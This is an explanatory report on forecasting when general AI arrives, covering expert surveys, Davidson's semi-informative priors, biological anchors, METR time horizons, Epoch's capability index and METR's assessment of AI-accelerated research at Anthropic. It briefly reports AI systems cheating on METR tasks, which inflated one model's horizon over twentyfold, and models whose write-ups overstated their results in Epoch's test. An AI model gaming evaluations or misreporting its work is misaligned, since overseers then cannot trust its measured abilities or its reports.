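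Matching the definitions sometimes makes a disagreement larger. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) would almost certainly meet LEAP's standard of performance too. LEAP's milestone is easier, so it ought to come first, yet the panel dates it ten years later than the researchers dated HLMI. Some of that gap is due to the conditions, because the researchers assumed that science would go on undisturbed, while the panellists had to allow for the time it takes to sell a system and agree about it. The method of combining answers matters at least as much. In Adamczewski's version, which uses medians and includes the question about occupations, the researchers give a 20% chance by 2048. The LEAP experts give about 40% by 2050, so on that reading the LEAP experts are more optimistic than the researchers.

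LEAP offers the fairest comparison between AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in other kinds of forecasting, because both groups answered the same question in the same few weeks. Their median forecasts were only three years apart. This suggests that the much earlier dates from Metaculus have more to do with its easier tests and self-selected forecasters than with forecasting skill.

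## Forecasts that extend past trends

Experts rarely give all the reasons behind a date, which makes their forecasts hard to check. A forecaster who extends a trend has to state the assumptions, and a reader can change any of them to see how far the date moves. Some of these forecasts use little more than the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build general AI. Others use estimates of how much computing power general AI will take, or measurements of what AI systems can already do.

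### Counting years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that before any trials, every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

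Suppose a team has tried for three years to build a new machine and failed. Its chance of success next year is 1/5, and if it fails again, its chance the year after is 1/6. The team therefore has a 4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3 chance of failing in both years, and a 1/3 chance of succeeding within two years.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to general AI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing general AI. The chance of another 16 years without it was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which left about a 20% chance of general AI by 2036.

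Davidson thinks that figure is much too high, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of general AI within ten years, or 99% if each trial were a month instead of a year, even though the research would have been the same.

His solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is

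*P* = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson chose *N* by looking at how often a new technology transforms work and at other ambitious research, including 11 scientific and technological efforts that took a median of 75 years. His range was 100 to 1,000. The central value, 300, gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, that general AI arrives by 2036.

The chance is higher if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Because both were growing fast, many more trials would fit into the years before 2036.

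| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions, with some weight on general AI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

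A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, objected that nothing in AI research clearly counts as a "first trial". Davidson replies in the report that the inputs matter far more than the idea of separate trials. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of that in his own model.

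A more serious weakness is that the method ignores how close researchers are to general AI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were still far from that goal. The forecasts are now probably too low. At the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure, the central calendar-year version gives only a 2.6% chance of general AI by 2036. It counts the past six years as six more failures, even though AI systems have learned to prove major theorems in that time.

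The figure is still useful as a starting point. To move from Davidson's 8% to an 80% chance of general AI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence 46 times as likely if general AI is coming by then as if it is not. Rapid progress may well be evidence that strong, but the forecaster has to argue that it is.

### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who like Davidson worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate how much computing power developers would need. Her forecast was for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It has five steps:

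1. Estimate how much computing the brain does. A common figure, from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, is 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train an equally capable AI system. Cotra used several comparisons, which she called biological anchors.
3. Decide how likely each comparison is to be right, which gives a probability for every possible amount of computing.
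4. Forecast how much computing a developer will be able to afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.
5. For each year, add up the probability of all the amounts that a developer could afford by then.

The lowest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor is all the computing evolution needed to produce the brain. Other anchors start from the size of the brain or the genome and estimate how much training a neural network of that size would need. These estimates also depend on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, since training takes more computing when feedback is slow.

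A simplified example shows how to convert these amounts into years. Suppose developers could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020, and effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold every three years. They would reach 10²⁷ in 2029, 10³⁰ in 2038 and 10³⁶ in 2056. Someone who sees a 20% chance that 10²⁷ is enough, a 50% chance for 10³⁰ and a 70% chance for 10³⁶ would have a median forecast of 2038. If tenfold growth takes four years, the median moves to 2044.

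Cotra's own median was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for transformative AI and partly because she had become more confident that larger neural networks would reach it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared her original model with four others, filling in some of the dates itself:

| Model | What it extends | 10% date | Median | Chance by 2100 |
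|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power for training | 2031 | 2052 | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years and effort without success | 2044 | After 2100 | 20% |
| Insights | The rate of major discoveries in AI | 2060 | After 3000 | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards copying a brain in software | 2047 | 2064 | 88% |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 2042 | After 2100 | 21% |

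Epoch's staff gave the biological anchors the most weight, half of the total on average, although individual weights included 42% and 83%. They gave Davidson's model 28%.

The main weakness of the anchors is their wide range. Epoch AI reports estimates from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, and if available computation grew tenfold every three years, it would take 84 years to span that range. The median therefore depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor, which is a personal judgement much like a survey answer.

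Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computing one uses reveals little about how much the other needs. He also argued that a new algorithm could suddenly make general AI possible with much less computing. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but assumed they would improve steadily. The brain is still the only working example of general intelligence, so it gives some idea of how much computing might be enough. It does not set a minimum, because engineers may find a design that needs less.

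### Measuring capability by the length of a task

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures what AI agents can do by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent itself may finish much faster or slower than the person.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, such as these:

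| Task | Time a person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick out a particular kind of program from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing financial trades run many times faster | 8 hours |

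To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

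The professionals did not know the projects beforehand. When METR tested problems from its own software, contractors unfamiliar with the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape as tasks get longer, to the agent's successes and failures. Their formula uses the logarithm of task length and is equivalent to

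*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the length at which *p* is 0.5), and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where *p* is 0.8, is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

If the 50% horizon *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.86, the agent succeeds on 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. In the original study, the 80% horizons were likewise four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

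An AI agent's success rate is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could already give them to the agent, even though its average success rate is only about half.

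Work that nobody checks needs a much higher success rate. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of *h*. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

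### A trend that has become steeper

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. The best models in between lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, and found almost the same rate for the 80% horizon.

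METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the measurements with 228 tasks:

| Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2019, revised tasks where available | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the faster recent trend comes from the choice of tasks. Revising the tasks lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But the original tasks also show a speed-up, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The estimates for the latest period are based on only a few models, so it is more certain that the trend sped up than by how much.

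The same proportional increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete does not always mean the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they measured the systems' ability without converting it into human time, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart. But they see no reason to assume that tasks much longer than today's will follow the same pattern.

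Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which it would succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's range for this length was 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

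In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons and warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian report that this model was the last one on the chart. Cheating made the next major measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the 50% horizon was more than twenty times as long if successes achieved by cheating counted as real. METR did not consider any of its estimates for the model robust.

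### From a trend to a date

The 80% horizon is still short enough to measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it stood at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from *h*₀ to a target *H* is

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀)

If the target is a year of full-time work, or 2,000 hours, getting there from 3.1 hours requires a 645-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. These would take 37 months at four months each, ending in mid-2029, or 65 months at seven months each, ending in late 2031.

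| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings | Every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 1.4 | September 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
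| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | January 2030 | March 2031 | November 2034 |

Many forecasters expect the trend to slow. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both dates are later than even the seven-month trend implies.

The one-year target comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated the current doubling time at four months, and Lifland estimated it at 4.5. Lowering the target removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's rate. The doubling time matters more, because raising it from four months to seven would delay reaching the one-year target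 by over two years.

No horizon is known to be equivalent to general AI. Kwa and colleagues chose one month for their forecast partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. Their central estimate is that AI will reach a 50% horizon of one month in mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues. The forecast is for software tasks, and an AI system that could do a month of programming might still be unable to run a business or teach a class.

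It is also unclear what would count as a year-long task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. Much of an employee's work in a year can be divided this way, so an AI system with a horizon well below 2,000 hours might replace the employee. But a research programme in which each experiment depends on the last may need a longer horizon than any in the table.

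### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and goals that are hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

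If this pattern holds for real work, messiness delays the date without stopping progress. If the horizon for real work is ten times shorter than the one METR measures, the agent needs another 3.3 doublings, which add 13 months if each doubling takes four months, or 23 months if each takes seven. If it is a thousand times shorter, the delay is 40 or 70 months. A large error in the starting point therefore has a fairly small effect on the date, provided that the horizon for real work grows as fast as the measured one.

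METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). General AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its arrival date depends on the fields where AI is weakest. AI could reach a given horizon in programming years before it does so in those fields.

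In some fields, task length may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time people needed to answer questions about videos poorly predicted whether AI would succeed, and another study that found the same for a wide range of economically useful tasks. AI can easily do some tasks that take people a very long time, but has difficulty with some simple spatial problems. A forecaster cannot extend a time horizon in a field where longer tasks are not reliably harder for AI.

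### When the doubling time changes

Kwa and colleagues expect better training of agents, and eventually the use of AI in AI research, to speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. A small, regular change in the doubling time has a large effect on the forecast date.

These projections also start from a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, with a first doubling that takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 25 months, in June 2028, a year earlier than on the steady trend. If each takes 10% more time, it reaches 2,000 hours after about 57 months, in early 2031.

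In the accelerating version, the doubling times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. However many of them there are, they never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by September 2029. An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon. The acceleration also means that the exact target hardly affects the forecast date. The horizon reaches the length of a 40-year career after 31 months, only six months after it reaches a single year.

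METR's data cannot yet show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. But an acceleration that began in 2024 would have had little time to show up in that comparison. The case for a shrinking doubling time has to rest mainly on a theory of why progress will accelerate, such as models in which AI speeds up its own development.

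### Epoch's capability index

A second measure of progress avoids the need to time people. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *p* is the model's expected result, *C* is its ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply results rise with ability. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark has an ability equal to its difficulty. Two models that have taken different tests can still be compared if other models have taken both. This keeps the index useful when models master a benchmark, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, often happens within two years of its release.

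In December 2025 Epoch reported that the best models had been gaining about 15 points a year on its index since around April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The change came at roughly the same time as the one in METR's data, which makes it less likely that either change is just a product of the chosen tasks. But the two measures are only partly independent, because they cover many of the same models and both are weighted towards skills that a computer can score.

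The speed-up also coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which developers train by rewarding correct results. Developers initially spent a small share of their computing power on this training and could increase that share quickly. If this training was the main cause of the speed-up, progress may slow again once it takes up most of the computing power, though progress may not slow if AI's growing help with research is now adding to the pace.

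It is harder to forecast a date from the index than from the time horizon because the index's points have no everyday meaning. The proposal to reserve a quarter of computing power for safety set its deadline at 205 points, and the latest GPT model it cited had 169. Gaining the other 36 points would take about 2.4 years at the recent pace and 4.5 years at the earlier one. The index cannot show whether a model with 205 points could do an office job or an AI researcher's job.

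## Forecasts from AI's part in AI research

A forecaster can reliably extend a trend only while its causes keep changing at the same pace. People did nearly all the research behind AI's past progress, and companies hired more of them each year. If AI now does a growing share of the research, extending the old trend gives dates for general AI that are too late.

How much too late a forecast is depends on how much AI helps with AI research, and experts disagree about that. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a record of a July 2025 workshop, reports that some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates sharply.

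### A model of the feedback

A single equation covers the main forces:

*g* = *c* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much capability the software gets from a given amount of computing power, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of *A*. *L* is research labour, *K* is the computing power for experiments and *c* sets the scale. The exponents *a* and *b* set how strongly progress responds to labour and to computing power, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

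As long as people do the research, *L* grows through hiring and *K* through investment. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this growth used to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which kept progress steady.

Once AI does the research, *L* grows with *A* itself, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. If *K* stays fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a*−*β*). Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that the software's quality takes three months to double when AI takes over:

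| *β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% shorter | 16 months |
| 0.5 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.75 | 19% longer | 74 months |

In the first case, the doublings take no more than 19 months in total, however many there are. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, but perhaps only after an enormous gain. The research organisation Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, and thinks it could be especially fast because it wouldn't require new factories. In the last case, AI gives research a boost that then fades. The boost could still be large, since Forethought expects that companies could soon run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

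The equation assumes that extra labour always helps, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress instead depends on the harmonic mean of labour *L* and computing power *K*, 2/(1/*L* + 1/*K*), and both start at 1, then ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research only 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour only doubles its speed. After that, research slows as ideas get harder, even if *β* is small. A runaway therefore requires that ideas do not get harder too quickly and that AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

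### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates with a more detailed model of this loop. The model's milestones are, in order, Automated Coder, SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence. At each level of effective compute, it estimates how much AI speeds up coding and how good AI's research judgement is. These two estimates set the pace of software research, which determines how fast effective compute grows.

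The AI Futures Project's model converts effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, into points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the model started from a score of 161 and a gain of 15 points a year.

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to forecast when Automated Coder would arrive, but nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 index points, to a level that they guess an Automated Coder would bring. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

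They assume that the gain from AI, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at Automated Coder and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are in the first row of this table, and each of the other rows changes one of them:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
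| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The figure of 4 is the average Anthropic's staff reported in April, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The forecast date shifts by more than two and a half years depending on which of these is used for the present. Uncertainty about what an Automated Coder needs has much less effect on the date.

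Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizon, revenue and uplift, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

Research judgement, or "research taste", means knowing which experiments are worth running, and it matters most once AI can do the coding. The model requires estimates of how fast AI's judgement improves and how much more valuable the best researchers' judgement is than a median researcher's. Its estimate for the second is around four. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts on research judgement, at least where the answers can be checked.

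The model leaves out some things that would speed up progress, such as AI designing and making chips, and others that could slow it down, such as a shortage of training data. It gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead lowered to 60%. One of his reasons was that poor alignment might become the bottleneck, since engineers gain less from an agent they cannot trust.

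The authors' forecasts for Automated Coder, after such adjustments, were:

| Author | Median at the start of 2026 | Median in April | 10% date in August | Median in August | 90% date in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | Not given here | Not given here | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

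Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their 90% dates are forty years apart.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's staff could not search Anthropic's systems freely and that the company refused some of their requests for data.

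Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

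Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggested that the scores in METR's chart also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The jump would not repeat each year, so the lasting acceleration is smaller on this reading. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

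METR's staff guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. They thought other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

Readers cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the private case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its split of computing power between capability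 and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Capability grows through both better software and larger training runs, and here only the software research has accelerated. If software normally provides a share *σ* of the growth, an overall speed-up of *s* requires software progress to speed up by

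1 + (*s* − 1)/*σ*

With *s* at 2 and *σ* between 1/2 and 2/3, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore puts the present figure at about ten. She compares it to every researcher having ten working days for each day that passes, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

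Anthropic's staff informally estimate that its internal models make them 12 times as productive, but such estimates have been unreliable. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

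A controlled trial would normally settle the matter, but people increasingly refuse to join one. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers had stayed out of its latest trial because they did not want to work without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it considers too low.

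Kwa (2026), of METR, used output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of researchers' time and the rest of the job could not be sped up or skipped, faster coding could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the rest of the job limits output less than this, and Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. One reply to Kwa was that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before, so much of the extra code may add little.

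### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the measured acceleration to AI gives about that figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

The estimates behind the August forecast help explain the surprise. Kokotajlo had drawn partly on Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI had multiplied the output of AI research labour by 1.7. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.7) and overall progress only 15–20% faster. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast on the same assumptions, labour would have to be about four to six times as productive. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt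 had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the model's structure and its parameters but reached no firm conclusion. They then forecast SAR in several ways:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
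| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained with each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, assuming a runaway | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because several depend on data from Anthropic. The February date is the weakest. At Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 reached the required speed-up, and in those runs AI usually already had unusually good research judgement by September 2026. If the model underestimated the acceleration for some other reason, those runs could be misleading. The date is also later when the runs must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

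All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo gave even odds that SAR would arrive by the end of 2028.

Their change of mind depends heavily on which of METR's figures is right. If progress has sped up only 1.4 times, as the comparison with all developers suggests, and AI caused 80% of that, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.32 times. That is close to what Greenblatt had expected, so it gives much less reason to move the date.

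In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the public evidence in *Import AI 455* and estimated a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could build its own successor without people (Clark, 2026).

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from something like faster growth in computing power.

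In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private text that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

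In early November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

The statement is therefore partly a forecast. It comes from people who can see unreleased models and the evidence METR had to leave out, but it does not independently confirm METR's measurement. Anthropic and Cotra also disagree about the present, because Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already crossed the threshold.

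### Tests of AI working alone

AI gets much weaker results when it does research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After the models had spent thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

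Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that an agent can finish a project without producing research that experts accept.

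Wen and colleagues' AI agents did far better than people on an alignment problem, but they only had to beat a week of human work tuning existing methods. The models in Epoch's test had to match one of the field's recent successes. AI may already do better than an ordinary week of human research and still fall well short of the best human ideas.

These results are consistent with METR's main finding, because METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch and Kirgis tested what AI can do without people. AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments even if people still choose the important ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

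The tests are harder to reconcile with the forecast that SAR will arrive in 2027, because SAR would require a company to prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team. The models Epoch tested would fall far short of that standard, but they are no longer the newest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

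### Experiments, judgement and review

Even if AI's abilities keep growing, other factors may limit the pace of research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR could examine the question.

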